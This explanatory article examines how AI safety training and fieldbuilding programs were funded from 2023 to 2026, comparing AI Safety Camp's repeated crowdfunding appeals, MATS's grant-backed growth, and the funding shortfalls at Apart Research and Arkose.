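In January 2024, with 130 people working on 26 projects, AI Safety Camp warned that this edition might be its last. The organizers wrote that they had no savings left to support themselves if they volunteered again. A former participant had given €5,000, and five donors had pledged $7,000 on Manifund, where the campaign needed $28,000 to succeed. Manifund's staff extended the deadline by two weeks, and the campaign raised $65,500. With $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from SFF's speculation grantors, AI Safety Camp had $103,000 for its tenth edition.

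The organizers had published two budgets for that edition. The cheaper one, at $58,000, paid two people for four months, long enough to start the projects but not to support the teams afterwards. The normal budget was $313,000, with three organizers for six months and $185,000 in stipends. The organizers had enough money for the cheaper version, with some left over. AI Safety Camp restricted stipends to people in low-income countries. It offered $1,000 each to 42 team members and turned down 81 other requests. A month before the edition began, the organizers were still looking for money for these stipends.

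The tenth AI Safety Camp ran from January to April 2025, and the organizers were already raising money for the eleventh when it began. In January they had $6,000 in pledges towards a $15,000 minimum, with a deadline of 1 February. They expected to take other jobs if the campaign failed.

### What each amount would buy

The camp offered donors four versions of the eleventh edition. The last column below is calculated from the organizers' figures.

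| Amount raised | What it pays for | Projects | Cost of each project added |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | A small income for two organizers, with no official edition | 10 | – |
| $40,000 | Two organizers to run a full edition | 25 | $1,700 |
| $70,000 | A third organizer | 35 | $3,000 |
| $300,000 | Stipends for participants | 40 | $46,000 |

At the lowest funding level, donations and the camp's leftover $21,000 would pay $18,000 each to Ellen and Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher who had joined as an organizer. They would help with projects informally, perhaps only with past participants, and return to full editions when funders had more money. They argued that restarting the camp with new people would cost more than keeping it going. If donations reached $40,000, each would earn $30,500. The third organizer would replace Linsefors, who was leaving.

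The first $70,000 provided most of the benefit. A donor who wanted as many projects as possible had little reason to give more, because the next $230,000 would add only five. That extra money would mainly let participants spend more time on research and less on side jobs.

The eleventh edition went ahead from January to April 2026. AI Safety Camp listed 27 public projects and still had only two organizers, so the edition closely resembled the $40,000 version.

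Before it began, SFF offered to match up to $110,000 in donations. AI Safety Camp raised $20,000 under this offer on a donation site and planned to spend SFF's share on stipends for people in low-income countries, teams' expenses and a $10,000 salary raise. Ellen then opened a Manifund campaign for the twelfth edition. In late January 2026, the campaign had six weeks left and no donations.

When AI Safety Camp's Manifund campaign opened, $90,000 in matching funds remained. By a later version of the appeal, that had fallen to $50,000. If SFF matched the $40,000 difference, donors and SFF had together provided about $80,000 since the campaign opened. The organizers wanted $126,000 for basic costs, about twice what they had budgeted for two organizers a year earlier. They hoped for another $54,000 to plan further ahead and hire a third person.

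The twelfth edition appears to be going ahead. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), updated on 4 November, lists its team applications as open from 13 to 29 November. These open only once research leads have finished their project plans, so preparations must be well advanced. The organizers have either found enough money or decided to start without it, as they did for the ninth edition.

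### Doubts about the projects

Linsefors pointed out that money had been scarce throughout AI safety since FTX collapsed, which explains much of the camp's trouble in 2023. But Coefficient Giving's spending on the field doubled between 2024 and 2025, and the camp was still appealing for fairly small sums afterwards, so funders' opinions of the camp must have mattered too.

Oliver Habryka assessed the camp for the LTFF, apparently for its 2023 edition, and recommended against a grant. In a comment reproduced under the camp's January 2024 appeal, he explained that he had judged the research leads and their projects directly and was unexcited about almost all of them. He considered funding only the few teams he liked. He still thought well of the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp, but found the new leads much weaker than those of past years.

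The organizers reported that the same person had evaluated their previous applications to both SFF and the LTFF. When they approached him again, he was too busy for a proper review and guessed that most of the new projects would not interest him much. The camp could therefore lose funding from both funders because of one person's taste.

Habryka's criticism was partly about how the camp chooses projects. The camp accepts any project that meets a minimum standard, rather than ranking proposals against one another. The standard includes a plausible account of how the work could reduce AI risk, and the camp rejects projects that might do harm. Linsefors argued that this openness produced both the projects Habryka liked and the ones he didn't. She also thought that many newcomers would learn more from a mediocre project than from studying alone.

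Some of the camp's supporters wanted it to be more selective. Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later led a project, thought newcomers would learn better judgment if every project needed a strong case for its usefulness. Linsefors replied that the camp already required a case that made sense. The Field Building Blog, whose writer founded an AI safety group in Hungary and had attended the camp, raised the concern that weak projects might discourage the best research leads from applying. But the writer had not studied the projects and was relying on other people's opinions of them.

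The camp has probably become more selective since then. For the ninth edition, the organizers rejected about a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the rest. They admitted that, as volunteers, they had settled for good-enough decisions. For the eleventh edition, Kralisch rejected 12 of the 31 research proposals he evaluated, or 39%. The later proposals may have been worse, but Kralisch was also salaried when he evaluated them, unlike the volunteers.

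Another critic, commenting on the January 2024 appeal, thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason to decline. He noted that MATS had become more prestigious and that only two of the papers on the camp's list dated from 2022 or later. A former participant replied that the list contained only eight papers. That makes six papers in the camp's first four years and two in the next two, too small a difference to show that quality had fallen. Linsefors added that most of the camp's value came from what participants learned and did later, which a list of papers written at the camp would not show.

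### Ellen's views and the "stop AI" projects

Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) safe. He therefore selects projects that aim to slow or stop its development, while the other organizer selects technical research. Linsefors, who thought that safe AI was probably possible, supported both kinds of work. In each of 2024 and 2025, the camp hosted about five stop-or-pause projects and about five times as many others.

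Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, made a small donation in 2025 but hesitated to give more, partly because of these projects. He thought campaigns to stop AI were polarizing and said he might even favor reaching general AI sooner. Ellen answered that slowing development would give alignment researchers more time, and that it wouldn't have to divide people if those researchers supported it.

In a later forum discussion, Habryka called work on stopping AI reasonable but gave Ellen as his main reason for not supporting the camp. He found Ellen's technical arguments incomprehensible and overconfident, and said he might otherwise have covered the camp's shortfall himself. Ellen complained that critics were dismissing him without identifying a mistake, and said other researchers were working on a mathematical version of his argument.

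None of this shows that Ellen's views made the camp worse. Linsefors said Ellen had not accepted any project that she would have rejected. The former participant who gave €5,000 also had a low opinion of Ellen's technical writing but considered the camp excellent. But Habryka said he had heard several people hesitate to apply because of Ellen. If that was common, the camp may have lost good applicants as well as donors.

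The Field Building Blog argued that paying Ellen's salary would do Open Philanthropy too much political harm, and suggested that he move the advocacy projects into a separate organization. The writer thought donors should at least be able to choose which kind of work to support. Ellen resisted this at first because he did not want the organizers to split into factions with separate budgets and unequal pay. Each organizer also spent at least half their time on work for the whole camp.

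The stop-or-pause projects put off some donors but attracted others. By late 2025 the organizers had partly given way and let donors who gave at least $5,000 choose an area to support. Two donors then gave a total of $15,000 for the stop-or-pause projects, three-quarters of the $20,000 the camp had raised by then under SFF's matching offer. Erik Leklem, a donor to Ellen's 2026 campaign, also gave to support work on slowing AI development.

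### Stipends, warnings and unsent applications

Commenting on the January 2025 appeal, one reader suspected that stipends accounted for over 80% of the camp's costs and less than 20% of its benefits. One of the organizers calculated that stipends made up 76% of the full budget and agreed that they provided not much more than 20% of the value. The smaller budgets contained no stipends, so this was a reason not to give the camp $300,000 but not a reason to refuse it $40,000. The organizer still thought stipends were probably worth paying to people in low-income countries.

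The size of the full budget may still have discouraged small donors. A commenter named Chris, replying to the Field Building Blog, suspected that people saw the $300,000 goal, assumed their donation would make no difference and overlooked the $15,000 minimum. He also warned the organizers that they could announce a possible last camp only so many times before donors wanted a plan for steadier finances. The 2026 appeal did not say the next camp might be the last, and it asked for money to plan beyond that edition.

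According to Ellen, Open Philanthropy had turned down the camp's request to replace the FTX money, but the camp had not applied to its regular grant programs. These favored university courses, people early in their careers and programs that selected "highly talented" young people, and the camp was none of these. Ellen had also heard that another organization had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked, which he and Linsefors were unwilling to do. He acknowledged that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had not helped. Linsefors was later preparing an application under a broader call, which would be the first time the camp asked Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, to fund its ordinary budget.

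Other donors could easily mistake that silence for a negative verdict. The Field Building Blog's writer had met dozens of people who liked the camp but thought somewhat less of it because nobody was funding it. Chen said he was mostly relying on what others had written, and was confused about why more donors weren't interested. Another donor offered to give only if other people gave about 30 times as much.

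Chen also wondered whether organizers were leaving because of the lack of money, and funders were staying away because of the lack of organizers. Linsefors said she was leaving because she was tired of running the same event. The organizers thought they had helped cause the crisis by spending little time meeting funders and explaining their views.

### The camp's track record

In its 2025 appeal, AI Safety Camp reported that its alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organizations, and that projects started at the camp had received $1.4 million in later grants.

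The grants are the easiest of these to check because the camp lists them individually. They add up to $1,378,000, 83% of which went to three of the 11 teams. One of the three, with $305,000, appears to be Ellen's own project on whether people can control advanced AI. SFF provided about $715,000 of the total and has also supported the camp itself. Open Philanthropy gave $200,000 to another team but did not fund the camp. Funders can save money by waiting to see which teams do well, but those teams start at the camp, which still needs funding.

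The number of jobs depends on what one counts as a job. The camp's breakdown by employer shows 29 jobs, one contract, at least 16 founders and several internships and scholarships. It includes a job at OpenAI, although the camp now considers positions there harmful on balance. The breakdown is probably incomplete, since the organizers list only the positions they know about.

For a more systematic estimate, the camp commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Arb Research. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Sam Holton and Yagudin, discloses that Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp and had friends in the community. The camp also lists Arb among the organizations that grew out of it. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organizers could comment before publication. Ellen agreed that readers should treat the results with caution.

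The evaluators first surveyed former participants. Because people who liked the camp might be more likely to answer, the evaluators also traced the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. They looked for people who did more AI safety research after the camp than before, and then judged whether each would have succeeded without the camp.

Arb Research concluded that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. The camp reported that an early estimate from the same work put the cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. But 5–10% of a group of 101 is only five to ten people, so if the evaluators misjudged two of them, the cost per researcher could change by a quarter or more.

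The evaluation also provides little evidence about Habryka's complaint. It covered the sixth edition, which took place in early 2022 and had many established mentors, whereas he was criticizing the research leads of a later edition. Holton was interested in repeating the analysis with the much larger eighth edition, which would have been a better test of the newer format.

A larger uncertainty is how much research the camp adds by helping someone into the field. In a rough calculation, Holton used the $30,000 figure and assumed that each new researcher would do the equivalent of ten years' work, after adjusting for quality and for how soon the work would happen. The camp would then produce one year of research for every $3,000. He thought this was similar to an estimate for ML Safety Scholars, the summer course that FTX had funded.

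Several alumni describe a smaller effect. JJ Hepburn, who later worked at the training organization AI Safety Support, thought the camp had got him working full-time in the field at least 18 months sooner. Ariel Gil, whose camp project became the AI Standards Lab, guessed that he would otherwise have started at least a year later. Bushnaq thought he would have needed another year or more, and might never have joined. If the camp brings someone into the field a year early, it adds about one year of research rather than ten, and the cost of each added year rises from $3,000 to $30,000.

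The camp's list of jobs and organizations doesn't account for people who would have entered the field anyway. Arb's evaluators tried to account for them, but had to guess what each person would have done without the camp. Comparing participants with similar applicants whom the research leads narrowly rejected would give firmer evidence. The tenth edition's 405 applications might be enough for this comparison, although research leads choose team members partly for skills that would also help them find work elsewhere.

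## How did MATS keep growing through the lean years?

MATS was also short of money in 2023, but it kept running two cohorts a year. It had doubled its cohorts from 30 participants to 60 by that summer, but growth slowed while money was tight, and the following winter's cohort had 63. The mentors MATS had chosen for that winter wanted more participants than it could pay for. By late 2025, it was taking about 100 people twice a year.

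### Who paid for each cohort

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has supported MATS since at least April 2022. This support is hard to trace in the funder's records because the money went to several organizations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity, held MATS's money until MATS incorporated in 2024, and AI Safety Support paid the stipends. Open Philanthropy also gave $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI company, for office space and operations so that an early Berkeley cohort could continue in London.

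The table below adds up the recipients' grants. Some figures come from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which publishes records of many grants Open Philanthropy recommended. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the 2022 grant to BERI. For winter 2023–24, the table adds $2,641,368 for BERI, from Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*, and $732,631 for AI Safety Support. For the next two cohorts, it adds $3,382,029 from Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* and $2,381,609 from Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. The larger extension grant comes from Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*. Dashes mark missing figures.

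| Cohort | Participants | Main grants | What the money covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before winter 2022–23 | 30 in an early cohort | A grant to BERI, April 2022 | The 2022 program | Good Ventures |
| Winter 2022–23 | – | $1,538,000, November 2022 | One cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | $1,240,840, plus a separate grant to BERI | One cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | $3,373,999, November 2023 | One cohort, and possibly some general costs | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
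| Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 | – | $5,763,638, May and June 2024 | Two cohorts | Open Philanthropy |
| Extensions, 2024–25 | – | $709,567, October 2024; $2,321,550, March 2025 | Research after the main phase | Longterm Wiki, Good Ventures |
| Summer 2025 | About 100 | About $23.6 million, reported for May 2025 | Two years | See below |
| Winter and summer 2026 | 120 planned in each | Same grant | Same two years | Kidd |
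| Autumn 2026 | – | Same grant, possibly with other money | Same two years | See below |

The 2024 grants came to about $2.9 million per cohort, 15% less than the total for winter 2023–24. Open Philanthropy's support may not have fallen, though, because it paid for some extensions separately in 2024 and 2025, and the earlier total may include general running costs.

Open Philanthropy reportedly awarded MATS a two-year grant of about $23.6 million in May 2025, but only about half of it appears in a primary record. MATS's *Financial Transparency*, the program's own list of donations, shows $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving on 23 July 2025. This would fit two equal yearly payments. The list has no cash donations for 2026, so it does not confirm the second.

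Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave MATS another $8.2 million in 2025. Altogether they provided $20.0 million that year, or 96% of the cash MATS listed. In 2024 the share from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was 65% of $6.2 million. It would be 89% if the $1.5 million that came through BERI was also its money, which is likely because it had given BERI a larger sum for MATS a few months earlier.

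### Fitting the cohort to the money

In 2023, Open Philanthropy's 12-month grant for running costs presumably paid MATS's eight full-time staff, so MATS could wait to see how much it raised for participants before deciding how many to admit.

MATS decided how many places to give each mentor based on how useful it thought one more participant would be, up to the mentor's own limit. An experienced mentor might get a fourth participant, but perhaps not an eighth, before a less experienced one got a first. When money was short, MATS could drop the places it valued least and run the rest of the program as planned.

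This also made small donations easy to use. Manifund's donors paid for 8.5 more participants in winter 2023–24, roughly one in seven of that cohort. Each participant cost $22,400, for a total of about $190,000.

MATS was short of money again for summer 2024. It planned to accept 37 to 61 of its 1,220 applicants (3–5%), which would have made the cohort no larger than the previous one. It asked donors for $24,400 per additional place and later announced that it needed no more money for that summer.

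MATS did not say who had closed the gap, but judging by the dates, it was probably Open Philanthropy, which made grants for the next two cohorts in May and June 2024. MATS received $3 million of that money on 11 June. Crowdfunding probably contributed much less. Later that year, Kidd counted about 11 extra participants whom Manifund's donors had supported so far, only two or three more than the previous winter's 8.5.

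MATS did little to prepare for a worse shortage. In its review of the winter 2023–24 program, it said it was unlikely to save much money for later cohorts if it could instead admit one more person to the next one, because even the people it narrowly rejected were generally talented. This made each cohort as large as possible but left MATS with smaller reserves if a grant came late.

### The stipend cut

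MATS also saved money by cutting its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after the summer 2023 cohort, citing alumni feedback. On average, the alumni it surveyed would have accepted $13.50 an hour. About 35% would have come without a stipend, and the others would have accepted $21.79 on average. The new rate was enough for 85% of them.

Some of these alumni had savings or a job to return to, and some had expected to earn less while changing careers. One would have come without a stipend but thought the stipend showed that the program was serious.

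MATS acknowledged that its survey could not include people who had stayed away because the pay was too low. Alumni also knew how useful the program had been, while applicants had to guess. MATS had heard of one person who was put off by the lower stipend. The survey gave MATS a reason to think the cut was safe, but a stronger reason to look for savings was that its budget was too small for the cohort it wanted.

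Its estimate that the cut made room for about 18 more people is plausible only if stipends had their own budget. Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $732,631 for that winter. If all of it went on stipends for ten weeks, it would have paid for about 61 people at $30 an hour or 46 at $40, a difference of 15. If the savings also had to cover housing, food and offices, at a total cost of $22,400 per participant, they would have made room for only about ten more people.

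MATS has since reversed the cut. The $1,600 a week it offers for winter 2027 comes to $40 an hour for a 40-hour week, the same rate as in summer 2023, though living costs have risen since.

### The expansion of 2026

By late 2025, Kidd was describing MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and asking other donors to help it expand. He wanted to increase the winter and summer cohorts from 100 fellows to 120, add an autumn cohort, and start a one- or two-year residency for senior researchers.

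MATS now plans three cohorts a year, and scheduled its first autumn cohort for 28 September to 4 December 2026, in Berkeley and London. It added a track on biosecurity and another for people who want to found organizations or help the field grow. It is less clear whether the winter and summer cohorts reached 120 fellows. MATS counted 446 alumni in late 2025 and 527 when it advertised the autumn program, but the later count may leave out fellows who were still on extensions.

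MATS now extends a larger share of its fellowships, and for longer. In summer 2023, it accepted 25 of its 60 participants for a four-month extension. It now says that more than 80% of fellows receive extensions of six to twelve months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month and a compute budget of $8,000 a month.

Six months of that stipend costs $46,080, more than the $40,800 Kidd gave as the cost of an additional fellow. If 80% of a 120-person cohort stayed for six months, their stipends would cost $4.4 million. Compute would add $4.6 million if they used the whole allowance. Admitting a fellow therefore commits MATS to spending much more than the cost of a place in the main program.

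### Why MATS did better than programs that nearly closed

The best-supported explanation is that MATS had a large, steady funder. Open Philanthropy kept supporting it during the November 2022 pause and funded every cohort that followed, but declined to replace AI Safety Camp's FTX money.

Other programs had this support too. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $1,686,290 for PIBBSS's 2025 summer fellowship, $350,000 for one run by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, $244,728 for one at the University of Chicago and $161,280 for Apart Research's hackathons. A grant for one activity does not necessarily keep the rest of an organization running, so the size and purpose of MATS's grants mattered as well as their source.

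The grant for running costs seems especially important. AI Safety Camp could shrink even more easily than MATS, since it had published budgets from $15,000 to $300,000. But it relied on its appeals to pay the organizers, who expected to take other jobs if the money didn't come, so donors had to worry that the camp might not run. MATS already had money for its basic costs, so it could raise funds for one more participant at a time, and a donor who gave $22,400 could expect to add a place.

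Nobody knows whether a flexible cohort size would have protected MATS from a deeper shortage. MATS admitted fewer people than its mentors wanted, but its summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts each had at least 60 participants. With only 20, it might have struggled to keep its staff busy or persuade mentors that the program was worth their time.

Well-known mentors probably helped MATS raise money. MATS said that a cohort's funding depended somewhat on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors. Habryka's main complaint about AI Safety Camp's projects also concerned the people leading them. However, Open Philanthropy did not explain in its grant descriptions why it chose MATS. Funding may also have helped MATS attract mentors, since a program that can pay for housing, stipends and support staff appeals more to them. For winter 2024–25, 78 mentors applied.

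There is less evidence that publishing alumni placements kept MATS growing. Graduates' careers did impress some individuals. On MATS's Manifund page, Tristan Hume mentioned Marius Hobbhahn, whose research at MATS had informed work at Anthropic and who later co-founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. But Open Philanthropy was already supporting MATS in April 2022, before MATS alumni had much time to build careers. AI Safety Camp also published its alumni's jobs and organizations, but still couldn't find a steady funder.

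### What happens when the two-year grant ends?

If the grant began in May 2025, it should end around May 2027, between the main phases of the winter and summer cohorts. MATS would still have to support winter fellows on extensions, some into 2028. Because MATS now arranges the funding for extensions itself, a funding gap would leave it with commitments to former cohorts as well as a new cohort to pay for.

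MATS's other donors could not replace Coefficient Giving. In 2025 they gave MATS about $880,000 in total, enough to add 21 fellows at $40,800 each if someone else paid the fixed costs. Manifund gave $10,400, about a quarter of the cost of adding one fellow. The AI companies on MATS's list gave computing credits or access to their products. The largest such gift with a stated value was $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026.

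Kidd has said that MATS needs diverse funding to run larger programs and support a wider range of research. Its size makes diverse funding harder to get. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, made only a token donation in one of Manifund's funding rounds because he thought the round was poorly suited to such a large program.

SFF could give more, but replacing $11.8 million would take nearly a fifth of the $63.1 million it recommended in its main 2026 round. Smaller programs that depend on SFF would then have to compete with MATS for what was left.

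Coefficient Giving is increasing its spending on AI safety, so it is unlikely to drop MATS suddenly in 2027. But if the two related funders gave a quarter less than in 2025, MATS would lose $5 million a year, enough to pay for about 120 fellows at $40,800 each, or one full cohort. MATS could save some of those places by shortening extensions, but fellows would then have less time to finish their research or find a job.

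## Why did some programs run out of money in 2025 while others expanded?

In June 2025, about a month after MATS reportedly received its two-year grant, two smaller organizations were running out of money. Apart Research, which runs hackathons and a research fellowship, was asking the public for nearly $1 million. Arkose, which introduced experienced machine learning researchers to AI safety through one-to-one calls, was about to close. That same year, Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

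### Apart's appeal

Apart Research selects people in stages. Anyone can enter a weekend hackathon, and promising teams spend about a month in its "Studio" turning their ideas into research proposals. The best then join a remote, part-time fellowship for three to six months. By June 2025, Apart counted more than 3,500 hackathon participants, 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed papers.

Apart's budget for the next 12 months was $954,800. Eight full-time staff accounted for $691,200 of this, which Apart calculated as 73%. Travel and other program costs came to $156,000, and the remaining $107,600 was for software, office rent and fiscal sponsorship. The budget had no line for stipends. A residential fellowship can save on stipends and housing by admitting fewer people, but Apart had few such costs, so a shortage of money would mostly mean losing staff.

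| Amount raised | What it would pay for | How long full programs would last |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | Automated tools for research and fieldbuilding, after cuts to staff and all programs | – |
| $238,700 | Research and events | Three months |
| $477,400 | Research and events | Until the end of 2025 |
| $954,800 | Research and events | Twelve months |

Apart Research had raised about $680,000 over the previous year from SFF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy, and its new campaign asked for 40% more than that (Apart Research, 2025). Early in the campaign, ten people had pledged a total of $346 on Manifund, where the minimum funding goal was $10,000, though Apart was also collecting donations elsewhere. The campaign eventually raised about $620,000.

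The money raised by the campaign would have lasted Apart Research until late February 2026 at the budgeted rate of spending. But by November 2025 Apart had only about four full-time staff. Halving the salary budget would have reduced a year's costs to about $609,000, almost exactly what the campaign had raised. The donations seem to have kept Apart running, but as a smaller organization than the appeal described.

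Apart reported that its smaller staff was working at capacity and could not support all its qualified applicants without more money. Since June, its count of fellows had stayed at 105 and the Studio's had risen only from 40 to 45, although these totals may leave out people who had not finished. Hackathons were easier to expand. Apart said it could double or triple the number of participants at little extra cost, and one event that November drew more than 1,000 people.

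### What Apart's leaders thought went wrong

Apart's leaders said they had expanded because they expected grants to keep growing as they had between 2022 and 2024. In hindsight, they thought Apart might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. Apart had been growing quickly for some time, and an earlier appeal had aimed to double hackathon participation in the first half of 2024.

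They had also been confident of another LTFF grant because they had outperformed their last one. They said the LTFF's evaluator rated the new application highly, but the fund could not afford a grant of that size. Open Philanthropy had given less than they hoped, and they said that funders were slow to answer and that they had limited contact with Open Philanthropy's staff. When each year's funding comes from only a few grants, three years of growth are weak evidence about a fourth, because a single refusal can end the trend.

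Apart also regretted relying too much on the idea that philanthropy would grow as AI advanced. Total philanthropy did grow very quickly in 2025, roughly as Apart had expected, but Apart misjudged how much of it would go to its own work.

The kind of money available made this worse. Apart's leaders said they could usually find grants for particular research projects but had few sources of money for running the organization. Open Philanthropy's January 2025 grant, for example, was for monthly hackathons, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*. But Apart's staff spent most of their working hours on the Studio and the fellowship.

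Apart also changed leaders during the campaign. Its founder, Esben Kran, became chairman and interim chief executive while he built Seldon, a for-profit company working on AI security. Apart had to explain to a donor how the two organizations would relate to each other. This change came too late to have caused the earlier rejections.

Apart was still recruiting in 2026, under a new chief executive, Jaime Raldúa. Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis* advertised a part-time fellowship, run with Atlas Computing, on specifying and checking code. Apart also offers an in-person fellowship of six to eight weeks, according to Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*. Both cover narrower subjects than Apart's general fellowship, which may make them easier to fund, since Apart's leaders had found that donors preferred to pay for specific research.

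### Arkose's closure

Arkose, a recruiting service, applied to the same funders as the training programs. Vael Gates, a former postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, founded it to reach people who already had careers in machine learning. Arkose emailed researchers who had published at major conferences and offered them a call about AI risks and ways to work on them. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of the people Arkose spoke to had only one call.

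In mid-2023, SFF gave Arkose $683,000, which Arkose expected to last until May or June 2025. Its costs were about $25,000 a month, or $1,000 per call. Arkose started fundraising well before the grant ran out, and at first would have accepted $75,000 to cover three months of further fundraising. At that point, its only other income in the past 12 months had been $10,000 from an SFF speculation grantor.

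By its last appeal, Arkose needed $200,000, which together with its remaining money would have lasted a year. Several funders had said it was close to their bar for funding. Arkose set the full $200,000 as its minimum on Manifund, and one person was interested in giving $8,000 if the total came close. Arkose later withdrew the request and announced it was closing. Over the previous year, it had applied to every major funder of AI safety fieldbuilding and received little or no feedback, and it decided not to change its work drastically without knowing what funders wanted.

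Arkose held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. About half filled in a survey right after the call, and 78% of those, roughly 126 people, said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. They make up 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to. In an earlier version of the survey, the most common estimate of the acceleration was one to three months.

If each of the 126 gained two months and everyone else gained nothing, Arkose added 21 years of involvement at about $15,000 a year. This low cost is hard to interpret because "involvement" could mean anything from reading a few papers to changing jobs. People also answered just after a friendly conversation, before they had acted on it. Arkose sent another survey six months later. Of the first 12 people to reply, five had applied for new jobs because of the call and three had done research they would not otherwise have done.

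Arkose itself worried that a single call might be too little to redirect an established career, and that it might run out of people to contact. The response rate to its emails fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after Victoria Brook took over from Gates in 2024. Arkose thought this was partly because it had already written to the people most likely to reply, and partly because Brook worked in Britain while many of the researchers lived in the United States. People rated her calls about as highly as Gates's.

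When a reader asked why funders had not been persuaded, Arkose guessed that they might have feared poor outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety. Another reader thought no other organization was doing the same work.

### Who received money instead

As Arkose had announced, Gates left to become head of community at FAR.AI, a research organization that also runs workshops and other events. FAR.AI raised over $30 million, and its main supporters in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, the science funder Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund, which a group of AI companies supports, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Arkose's final request was for less than 1% of that amount.

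Only a small part of FAR.AI's money was for training. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team, hold three workshops a year instead of two, and support at least 20 fellows annually. Adding 20 fellows at MATS's marginal cost of $40,800 each would take about $816,000 a year. FAR.AI believes its range of funders protects it against changes in funding, but it did not publish each funder's share, so it may still depend mainly on one.

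Dedicated training programs expanded too. ARENA's grant from Open Philanthropy more than tripled in 2025, and PIBBSS received nearly $1.7 million for that summer's fellowship. In 2026, Coefficient Giving granted Kairos, which runs SPAR, $50 million over two years. Split equally, that is $25 million a year, about 26 times the annual budget that Apart had struggled to raise.

### Why these two and not the others?

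Apart missed its fundraising goal by about $335,000, and Arkose needed $200,000. Together, that is about 0.15% of the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, so an overall shortage of money in the field is a poor explanation for their funding gaps.

Some smaller funders, however, had less to give. SFF's total fell in 2025, and the LTFF was short of money when Apart applied. Apart and Arkose depended on these funders more than MATS or ARENA did, and SFF was the only funder Arkose named in its appeals. A program that relied on smaller funders could therefore run short of money even while overall funding grew.

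A higher funding bar might also have contributed to Arkose's near miss, but Arkose could have fallen just short even if the bar hadn't changed. SFF had given it $683,000 in 2023, when money was scarce across the field. By mid-2025, funders had seen about 18 months of Arkose's results and could compare it with other organizations that had started or grown since.

Funders were still interested in training as a whole. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications from courses, bootcamps and fellowships, including part-time ones. The past grants it lists include BlueDot Impact's online courses, ML4Good's in-person bootcamps and MATS's residential program. SPAR is remote and part-time, like Apart's program, so Apart's format was probably not the obstacle. But Coefficient Giving thought that training in areas such as information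 security might be more neglected than training in technical alignment, which it had already funded several times. This could have made it less likely to fund another general program in technical safety.

Too few grantmakers may have been as serious a problem as too little money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff say they need to hire more grantmakers as quickly as they can. They were recruiting at the time, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, but they had also closed a call for proposals because they could not both run it and look for people to start projects the field lacked. Coefficient Giving gave a similar reason for closing its AI governance call on 25 January 2026, according to a copy of the notice kept by Longterm Wiki.

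Large grants appeal to funders with little staff time, because giving $20 million to one organization takes less work than giving $200,000 to each of 100. Looking for gaps also favors people the staff already know or can easily find. Apart's leaders regretted not spending more time with funders in San Francisco and London, where they could have answered doubts before the funders decided. But the funders who told Arkose it was close to their bar had presumably assessed its application, so a lack of staff can't fully explain that case.

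Weak evidence of impact is a more plausible explanation for Arkose's funding shortfall than for Apart's. Arkose relied mainly on short surveys and kept its best examples private to protect the people it had spoken to. Apart could point to published papers and 26 people placed at other organizations, though it could not say how many would have found similar work without its help. MATS and other expanding programs had the same difficulty.

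Overexpansion explains much of Apart's trouble but almost none of Arkose's. Arkose kept its spending steady and said it did not want to grow quickly. It was vulnerable because it depended on one large grant with a known end date and had no replacement.

The way the two organizations asked for money also affected what happened to them. Apart offered donors several levels of funding and could survive on about two-thirds of its budget by shrinking. By the end, Arkose would accept funding only if it covered a full year. This protected donors from paying for a few extra months before closure, but it ruled out continuing at a smaller size, which may not have been possible anyway with only two main staff.

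### The expansion of 2026

Coefficient Giving's growth sped up in 2026. In August alone, it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also started Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious new projects, but said it would prioritize results over moving money where the two conflicted.

Coefficient Giving is also trying to train more grantmakers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship with the funder's program officers. Fellows assess proposals, interview experts and try to persuade people to start neglected projects. If this works, more small organizations may at least get a proper answer to their funding requests.

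Some funders now make longer commitments to small organizations. ALTER (2026), an Israeli group that works mainly on AI policy, tentatively expected grants from Coefficient Giving and SFF to cover its basic budget until the end of 2028. At Arkose's level of spending, similar coverage would cost $300,000 a year.

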